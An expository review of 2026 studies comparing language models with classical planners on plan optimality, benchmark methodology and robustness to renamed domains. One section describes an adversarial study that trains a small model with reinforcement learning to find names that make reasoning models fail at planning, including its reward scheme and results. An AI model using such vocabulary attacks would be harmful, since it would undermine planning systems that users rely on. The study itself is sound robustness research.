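Counting solved instances treats a wasteful plan and a short one as equal. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, looked at plan length. They gave Gemini 3 Pro large Blocksworld problems in which only a few blocks matter. To reach each of these goal blocks, the solver moves everything on top of it to the table, and then it builds the goal blocks into one tower. Moving a block takes two actions, so the shortest plan has

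*C* = 2 × (total number of blocks on top of the goal blocks) + 2 × (number of goal blocks − 1)

actions. In their simplest large problem, b3 has to end up on b16. Seven blocks cover b3 and three cover b16, which gives 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 actions.

Bohnet and colleagues varied the problems in four ways. The table shows how many plans were valid and, for Gemini, how many of those were as short as possible.

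| What grows | Instances | Gemini 3 Pro, valid | Of these, shortest | LAMA, valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of towers, one goal block in each | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Number of towers, two goal blocks in each | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |
| Height of the towers, with 12 towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| Height, towers and goal blocks together | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |

Gemini solved 61 of the 174 instances, and 43 of its plans were as short as possible. LAMA solved 24 instances, and an optimal planner solved almost none. The main text gives a success rate of about 58% on the first two sets, but the detailed results give 33% and 36%.

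The planners had only 60 seconds, however, and the instances suit a language model. With 12 towers of about 50 blocks, the solution takes only 69 actions because almost all the blocks are irrelevant. But 600 blocks allow about 720,000 different stacking and unstacking actions, and planners like LAMA list the possible actions before they search, which may have taken much of LAMA's minute. In the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues, with 30 minutes per instance, LAMA solved more Blocksworld instances than GPT-5.

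Gemini found the shortest plan when the obvious method happened to produce it. With two goal blocks per tower, the shortest plan moves some of them straight onto the goal tower while clearing the rest. Gemini found a shortest plan for only 5 of 50 such problems, and its other valid plans were typically 25–35% too long. At eight towers, LAMA found an optimal plan of 84 actions, while Gemini's had 110. At 20 towers, LAMA's plan had 614 actions and Gemini's had 302, though 238 would have been enough.

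In the same study, Gemini used about 47 reasoning tokens per action of the shortest plan, whatever the size of the problem. One would expect this if the model traces the towers block by block, as the published summaries of its reasoning describe. Failed attempts tended to use the most tokens, and on some large problems Gemini returned just 2 or 16 actions where hundreds were needed.

(Bohnet and colleagues also credit earlier models with solving Blocksworld instances of 477 blocks and writing plans of 1,194 steps. In the study by Corrêa and colleagues, 477 is the size of the largest instance, and 1,194 is the length of LAMA's longest plan. The models' longest valid plans there had more than 500 steps.)

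Planners keep a clear advantage when someone needs to know that no better plan exists. An optimal planner proves this as long as the problem is small enough for it to finish, while a language model provides no proof. Checking that a plan is optimal is, in general, as hard as planning itself. Bohnet and colleagues could recognise a shortest plan only because they had built problems with a known answer.

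### Rules for a fair comparison

The outcomes above depend a lot on time limits, domains and baselines. Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2025), in *Make Planning Research Rigorous Again!*, set out rules for such tests that draw on the competition's experience. They presented an expanded version in 2026 at ICML, a machine learning conference, as *Position* (Katz, Kokel and colleagues, 2026). Its main rules are these:

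- State whether the task is satisficing or optimal planning, and give the planner's exact settings.
- Check plans with an independent validator, not with another language model.
- Compare with strong planners built for the same kind of problem, under the same limits on time and memory.
- Test on many domains, with instances of increasing difficulty.
- Generate new instances. Solutions to the public ones are available online, and generators exist for more than 60 domains.
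- Make sure that larger instances are really harder. If a Blocksworld test has up to 20 blocks but only plans of up to ten actions, the solver never moves more than five blocks.
- Report all the resources used, including the number of model calls and retries.

For satisficing planning, Katz and colleagues also recommend the competition's quality score, which divides the cost of the best known plan by the cost of the plan found. On the problem with 20 towers, Gemini would score 238/302 = 0.79 and LAMA 238/614 = 0.39, whereas a count of solved problems gives each 1.

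They are stricter about optimal planning. The competition's optimal track disqualifies a planner that returns a suboptimal plan, so they consider it meaningless to count how often a solver without guarantees happens to find a shortest plan. They are right for anyone who needs proof that a plan is optimal, but the count in Bohnet and colleagues' study is still useful to someone who only wants short plans.

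They also discuss the common defence that a validator makes an unreliable model safe because one can retry until a plan passes. This can work for a model like o1-preview, which solved about a quarter of the long Blocksworld instances on the first attempt, but not for one that succeeds once in a million attempts. Valid plans become rarer as problems grow, so a study of this kind should report how many attempts it needed.

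Corrêa and colleagues cite these rules and follow most of them. They do not score plan quality, and a model accessed through an online service can't run on the same hardware as a planner.

*SafeGen-LLM* (2026) shows why the settings matter. GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld and all 48 Grippers problems, taking about 102 seconds each, while Fast Downward solved 13 in Blocksworld and 7 in Grippers within 300 seconds. The paper deliberately used instances that are hard for planners. Even so, 7 of 48 is a poor result in Grippers, where LAMA solved every problem in the 2023 experiment, so Fast Downward may have been required to find optimal plans, or the instances may have been very large.

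*Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2, when it wrote the plans itself, solved 6.2% of problems in Blocksworld, 42.3% in Logistics and 64.2% in Zenotravel, a domain about passengers and aircraft. Claude 4.6 solved 60.5%, 56.1% and 97.9%, respectively.

GPT-5.2 solved every Blocksworld problem in the first study and almost none in another. The studies used different problems and prompts, and the model may also have reasoned for different lengths of time, which users can set. It averaged 102 seconds per problem in the first study, which suggests long reasoning. A model's success rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the problems, prompt and reasoning setting.

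### PlanBench since 2025, with and without a planner

The same difficulty affects the newest PlanBench scores. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* tests GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash on 50 problems from each of four PlanBench sets, three times over. Each model first writes its own plans from an English description. It then works within a system that uses a planner:

1. The model turns the description into a structured summary and then into PDDL files.
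2. A planner such as Fast Downward searches for a plan.
3. If something goes wrong, the model reads the error logs and chooses a specialised prompt, or "agent", to repair the files. One agent fixes syntax, for example, and another looks for missing constraints.
4. After at most four rounds, the model translates the plan back into English.

The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

| PlanBench set | GPT-5.4 alone | GPT-5.4 with planner | Gemini 3 Flash alone | Gemini 3 Flash with planner |
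|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depots | 21.3 | 90.0 | 99.2 | 99.0 |
| Logistics | 49.3 | 100 | 96.8 | 97.5 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 33.3 | 100 | 97.0 | 97.3 |
| Renamed Logistics | 7.3 | 100 | 97.5 | 97.3 |

Gemini 3 Flash had almost nothing to gain from a planner. GPT-5.4 improved a great deal with one, but its scores without a planner are suspiciously low. GPT-5-mini, an older and smaller model, averaged 76.6% on the same four sets, and in 2024 o1-preview solved 94% of the Logistics instances it was given. The paper doesn't state GPT-5.4's reasoning setting, but the scores look like those of a model that used little or no reasoning, so they are weak evidence of what GPT-5.4 can do.

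GPT-5-mini judged the plans by comparing them with reference answers, which breaks one of Katz and colleagues' rules. When it judged the same GPT-5.4 answers three times, the scores for the four sets varied by 6 to 10 percentage points. This variation is too small to explain the difference between the two models, but large enough to make small differences meaningless.

The same system did less well on Floortile and Childsnack:

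| Model | Floortile alone | Floortile with planner | Childsnack alone | Childsnack with planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0 | 43.7 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 26.0 | 68.7 | 0 | 34.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10.5 | 53.8 | 5.2 | 53.3 |

A system that reads the planner's error logs may detect gaps like the missing tile connections that made LLM+P fail in Floortile. But the planner can solve only the problem the model describes, so mistakes in the PDDL files still limit how well the system performs.

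Using a logic solver can lower a model's accuracy. On Wizwand's leaderboard *Planning on Mystery Blocksworld* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini fell from 81% to 72.7% when it translated the problems for a solver, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 83.7% to 98.3%. An updated DeepSeek-R1 reached 79.7% without a solver, compared with 43.3% for the original version on PlanBench's leaderboard.

Barman, Tyreworld and Termes have had much less attention. Wizwand's *Planning on IPC domains (test)* (2026) lists GPT-4o at 0% in Barman and Termes and 15% in Tyreworld, the same scores GPT-4 got in 2023 when given one solved example. The two models' scores also match in three of the four other domains listed for both, so someone may have copied the GPT-4 figures instead of testing GPT-4o.

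Systems that use a planner score much higher on that leaderboard. GPT-4o with LLM+P reaches 100% in Barman and 90% in both Termes and Tyreworld, and DUPLEX, a newer combination of model and planner, reaches 100% in all three. Nobody appears to have repeated the o1-preview test in these domains with a 2026 reasoning model working without a planner. Planning scores for the newest models, GPT-6, Claude Fable and Gemini 4, don't seem to be available either.

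### Models that build planners

Seipp, one of the three researchers who found Gemini 3.1 Pro ahead of the planners, says using it as a planner is "still rarely the best choice". He argues in an invited talk, announced by the *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026) at ICAPS, the field's main conference, that having a model write parts of a planner is faster and cheaper and uses less energy.

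In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) have language models write Python heuristics that guide a planner's search. The model writes the heuristics once per domain, and the planner then searches for plans in new instances without calling the model again.

The model can also write a complete planning program for a domain. In *GenePlan* (2026), GPT-4o writes such programs and improves them over many rounds of an evolutionary process. On 240 problems from eight domains, the programs had an average quality score of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for Fast Downward with 30 minutes per problem. GPT-4o, which is not reasoning-trained, solves hardly any such problems when it writes the plans itself.

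Language models also scale well to larger problems when they only describe each problem and a solver finds the plan. Jiang, Huang and colleagues found in *Language Model Planners do not Scale, but do Formalizers?* that some models used this way kept perfect accuracy on Blocksworld problems with up to 10¹⁶⁵ possible states, roughly the number for 100 blocks. Models that wrote the plans themselves fell far behind as the problems grew.

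Katz, Kokel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Planning in the LLM Era* that the field is moving from models that write plans to models that write solvers, which people can verify and run with little compute. The guarantees still depend on what the model writes. A bad heuristic only slows down a sound search, but a complete program written by a model can contain mistakes that lead to invalid plans, so its plans need a validator just as plans written directly by the model do.

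## 2026: what happens when the names are replaced

A language model that solves a Blocksworld problem may have worked out the plan from the rules in the prompt, or it may have recognised a problem it saw many times in training and reused what it learned. Researchers replace the names in a domain to find out which. In early tests, GPT-4 solved almost no Mystery Blocksworld instances, and o1-preview went from solving all ten Tyreworld problems to solving two. Since 2025, replacing the names has lowered the best models' scores much less.

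### What a drop can show

A solver that used only the rules would do equally well with any names. If a model does worse after the names are replaced, that doesn't prove it was recalling answers, because renaming changes several things at once. It removes hints, such as the fact that you have to pick something up before putting it down. If the new names are ordinary words, they add false hints. Random strings also take more tokens than words like "stack", so every state the model writes down is longer and easier to copy wrongly.

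A score that doesn't drop after renaming is also ambiguous, because the model may recognise Blocksworld by its rules, as o1-preview may have done, and then apply the table trick. Renaming therefore tests whether a model depends on familiar words, but it can't rule out that the model depends on already knowing the problem.

*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* isolates the effect of names by renaming the facts of Blocksworld a few at a time. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with the original names to 40.0% with all of them replaced. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions were false. The malformed actions suggest that part of the drop came from trouble handling unfamiliar text rather than from choosing the wrong moves.

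### Competition problems with random names

The largest test is the second half of the comparison between frontier models and planners. Corrêa and colleagues copied each of their 360 instances and replaced every action, fact and object name with a random string. The table shows how many instances each model solved. The last two columns split the domains by whether Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised them despite the random names.

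| Model | Original names | Random names | Loss | Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban, Transport | Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers, Spanner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 6% | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 13% | 105 → 91 | 128 → 112 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 26% | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 12% | 63 → 56 | 98 → 86 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 41% | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |
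| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 5 → 0 | 15 → 0 |

(Gemini 2.5 Pro's 161 comes from the 2026 revision. The 2025 version reported 155.)

With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves three fewer instances than the planner Scorpion Maidu and four more than DecStar. Renaming can't affect the planners' results. GPT-5, which matched the planner LAMA on the original names, now solves 52 fewer instances than LAMA. GPT-4.1, which isn't a reasoning-trained model, no longer solves any.

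Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more Transport instances with random names than with the original ones, and Gemini 2.5 Pro solved ten more in Spanner. Given these gains and only one attempt per instance, a second run could noticeably change Gemini 3.1 Pro's loss of 14. The losses of GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 are too large for variation between runs to explain.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also reasoned for much longer on the renamed instances, sometimes up to its token limit. Corrêa and colleagues interpret this as extra work to make up for the missing cues. The token limit may have caused some of its failures, and rerunning those instances with a higher limit could test this.

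*EvoPlan* (2026) provides similar evidence from a system in which a language model proposes and repairs plans. The misleading words of Mystery Blocksworld made Qwen3-32B reason for longer, and it beat a rival method's score of 70% only when it was allowed more reasoning in each call. In the same experiments, models that directly wrote plans solved none of the renamed problems.

### Recognising a domain behind random names

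Gemini's visible reasoning shows that the model often worked out which domain it was dealing with. For example, it concluded from a grid and a rule about pushing that the problem was Sokoban. It consistently identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never Childsnack, Miconic, Rovers or Spanner.

Recognition alone can't explain the high score, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had a net loss of seven instances in each group. In the four domains it never identified, it solved 134 instances, compared with 141 under the original names. It lost four in Childsnack and one in each of the other three.

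However, the two groups differ in difficulty. In Spanner, Miconic and Childsnack, a simple rule is enough, and a model can work it out from the preconditions. Rovers is the exception, and Gemini solved few Rovers instances under either set of names (16 and 15). The model may also have recognised a domain without writing this down.

The other models' results suggest that recognition helped Gemini somewhat. GPT-5 lost 41% of its solved instances in the four domains that Gemini recognised and 17% in the other four. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24%, respectively. Blocksworld and Sokoban are common in textbooks and online, so their names may help models recall known methods, which Gemini could recover by recognising the rules. Alternatively, these domains may just require more careful tracking of the state, which random strings make harder. The totals are consistent with both explanations.

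### Which names do the most harm

GPT-4 and o1-preview had done worse with random strings than with misleading words. In newer results, misleading words are often harder. In *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models*, Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues (2026) gave QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, 300 four-block problems under 15 renamings. The model solved 96% with the original names and between 5% and 47% with the new ones.

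The new names hurt performance most when they formed a coherent but false story, such as a legal case or a year of gardening, or came in pairs that undo each other, such as "open" and "close". Unrelated words did less harm. Related words probably create expectations about what follows what, which the model has to keep ignoring.

When random strings replaced the names, QwQ-32B's output explicitly identified the problem as Blocksworld and translated the names back. This took about 2,000 tokens, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for the other renamings. Kharlapenko and colleagues infer that the model's training data included some version of the renamed domain.

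The researchers also averaged the model's internal activations for each action's name every 200 tokens, to get a list of numbers representing that action. Over roughly the first 7,000 tokens, the representations of the same action under different names became more alike, while those of different actions became less alike. The researchers then took representations from late in successful attempts and inserted them early in new ones, which raised accuracy from about 33% to as much as 43%.

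QwQ-32B thus seems to form a notion of what "attack" does in this particular problem, which helps it find a plan. The same change occurred, slightly more slowly, in the model QwQ-32B was trained from when it read the same reasoning. Reasoning training may therefore mainly teach the model to write enough text for this adaptation to happen.

*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models* tested a related skill, predicting the state of a game five steps ahead.

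In *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026), renaming lowered scores only slightly on average across 35 games. Dictionary words lowered them the most, generic placeholders less, and random strings the least. The paper's proposed explanation is that dictionary words conflict with the rules of the game, while random strings are easy to tell apart.

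Names matter less when a model writes a program instead of a plan. In *Language Models For Generalised PDDL Planning* (2025), models wrote planning programs for domains in which names had been replaced with symbols such as `p1`. Renaming often improved the functions they wrote to guide a planner's search, and in three domains their complete programs still solved every problem. A model must understand the rules to write such a program, but it doesn't have to track hundreds of oddly named facts.

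### Names chosen to make models fail

These studies used names that people or simple programs had picked. Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, instead trained a language model to find names that cause failure. The attacking model was a small one, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, and its training went as follows:

1. The researchers fine-tuned it on 500 sets of names that had already caused failure rates of 60% or more.
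2. The attacking model proposed several new sets of names, and a program inserted each set into a randomly chosen problem.
3. DeepSeek-V3.2, a reasoning model, tried to solve the renamed problem. A failure earned the attacking model a reward of 2 and a success earned nothing. It also received a small bonus for names far in meaning from the originals and a penalty for formatting mistakes.
4. After some of the failures, another model read DeepSeek's reasoning and noted which names had confused it. These notes went into later prompts for the attacking model.
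5. Reinforcement learning made the more successful kinds of names more likely, and the cycle began again.

The three easy tasks were Go To Object, Unlock, and Blocksworld with at most five blocks. In Go To Object, an agent on a small grid has to reach a particular object. In Unlock, it has to fetch a key and open a door. A solver confirmed that every renamed problem still had a solution.

The table shows the percentage of problems that four reasoning models solved from a single prompt. Each cell gives the results with the original names, with random English words and with the attacking model's names.

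| Model | Unlock | Go To Object | Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 83 / 73 / 14 | 97 / 94 / 29 | 89 / 56 / 33 |
| o4-mini | 93 / 57 / 16 | 100 / 94 / 60 | 92 / 44 / 40 |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 59 / 47 / 26 | 92 / 76 / 70 | 91 / 28 / 22 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83 / 80 / 55 | 98 / 94 / 81 | 93 / 21 / 12 |

The attack transferred to models it had not trained against, though it usually did less damage there. Obadinma and Zhu tested DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini with four planning methods on each task. Their headline figure, a drop of over 70% from the original success rate, holds in only about a third of these 24 combinations. With error reports and up to three attempts, DeepSeek-R1 still solved 76% of the Blocksworld problems. On that task, random words alone caused most of the drop for three of the four models. The attack lowered o4-mini's success rate from 44% with random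 words to 40%, a difference that could be chance.

The study did not test random strings as a separate baseline, so it can't show that the chosen names do more harm than random strings would. Some of the chosen names are themselves random strings, such as `kC?uTfK8e2iEa4p8t` in Unlock, where one object's name also begins with an unmatched bracket. In Blocksworld they are often long compounds that share parts, such as "improvisationalfurnacehypnoticsuggests" and "improvisationalplatorimshotmajestically". Names like these are easy to confuse, which may be why they do more harm than ordinary words. Length alone does not explain the harm, because in Go To Object the sets of names that caused most failures were shorter on average than the sets that caused few.

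On one Blocksworld problem that DeepSeek-R1 failed, its reasoning identified that a precondition of the first action was false. The reasoning included the line "Perhaps the objects are not what I think", but the model returned the plan anyway.

Obadinma and Zhu also asked the models to suggest a sensible replacement for each strange name, and then to plan with the replacements. o4-mini's success rate rose from 60% to 98% on Go To Object and from 40% to 64% on Blocksworld. DeepSeek-R1's rate on Blocksworld rose from 33% to 55%. Both models still scored well below their Blocksworld results with the original names. The models could therefore work out much of the meaning when asked, but often failed to do so while planning. The request did give them a useful hint by telling them that someone had corrupted the names. In 2023, even a correct glossary had helped GPT-4 little.

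### Two planning abilities

To plan, a solver has to track what each action does and know which situations it can reach. In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether these are separate abilities in language models. They used ACPBench-Hard, which has 1,040 questions about 13 planning domains, with 130 questions of each of eight types. The types include questions about which actions are possible now, what the state will be after an action, whether a fact can ever become true, and which facts must hold at some point in every plan (called landmarks).

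Eleven open models from the Qwen, Gemma and Granite families, with up to 27 billion parameters, answered the questions. They answered directly, after a chain of thought, or, in most cases, also with files for keeping track of a search.

The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its simplest form, each test-taker has an ability θ, each question has a difficulty *b*, and the probability of a correct answer is

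*P* = σ(θ − *b*), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)).

A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. Huang and colleagues compared this with versions that have two or more abilities. The best balance of fit and simplicity came from a version with two abilities whose probabilities multiply:

*P* = σ(θ₁ − *b*₁) × σ(θ₂ − *b*₂).

In this version, strength in one ability can't make up for weakness in the other. If a model has a 95% chance of meeting a question's demands on one ability and a 10% chance on the other, its chance of answering correctly is 9.5%, and perfecting the stronger ability would raise that only to 10%. The two-ability version predicted 86.1% of held-out answers correctly, a modest improvement over the single-ability version's 84.7%.

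Huang and colleagues call the two abilities operational reasoning (whether an action is allowed and what it changes) and structural enumeration (what is reachable and what every plan must pass through). The table shows how each changed in the Qwen3.5 models, on the θ scale.

| Change | Operational reasoning | Structural enumeration |
|---|---|---|
| Larger model (per unit of log size) | +4.34 | +0.07 |
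| Chain of thought instead of a direct answer | +1.81 | −0.39 |
| Search files instead of a direct answer | +1.97 | −1.19 |

Larger models and longer reasoning greatly improved operational reasoning but barely helped with structural enumeration. Giving Qwen3.5-27B a complete list of reachable states raised its accuracy on questions about reachable facts from 56.9% to 70.0%. When the model had to write a program to produce the list, its accuracy fell to 35.4%, mostly because the program described the problem incorrectly.

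None of these models is close to the frontier. DeepSeek-R1 has about 25 times as many parameters as the largest of them, and even o1 could write working search programs for small problems. The study also used the original names throughout. Its results fit the earlier finding that o1-preview was bad at recognising impossible problems, but they don't show that Gemini 3.1 Pro has the same weakness.

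### What each side can claim

Researchers who doubt that language models really plan can point out that every reasoning model in the competition-style comparison solved fewer instances when only the names changed, while the planners solved as many as before. A three-billion-parameter model could find names that made much larger models fail at fetching a key. This matters wherever names are arbitrary, as in automatically generated software interfaces, and an attacker who could change the names could exploit it. Where Gemini recognised a domain, it may have succeeded partly by recalling a known method.

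Their opponents can answer that a system that only matched familiar words would not solve 231 of 360 problems written in random strings, including some that DecStar, a competition winner, could not solve. Among OpenAI's models, the loss after renaming shrank from 100% for GPT-4.1 to 26% for GPT-5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6%. The experiments on QwQ-32B suggest how a model could solve renamed problems, since its internal representation of each action came to depend on the action's role in the problem. Even the attack study partly supports them, because the models could often recover the meaning of the names.

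Part of the disagreement is about whether planning means following the rules whatever the names are, as Fast Downward does, or finding valid plans from rules in an unfamiliar vocabulary. None of these models meets the first definition reliably, but the best ones meet the second on most of the competition-style problems.

It remains unclear whether the models recall methods for known domains, because all eight domains in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues were public before the test. A model may have learned how to solve Childsnack without naming it in its reasoning. A stronger test would compare the models with planners on domains with newly invented rules, chosen so that no known method fits.
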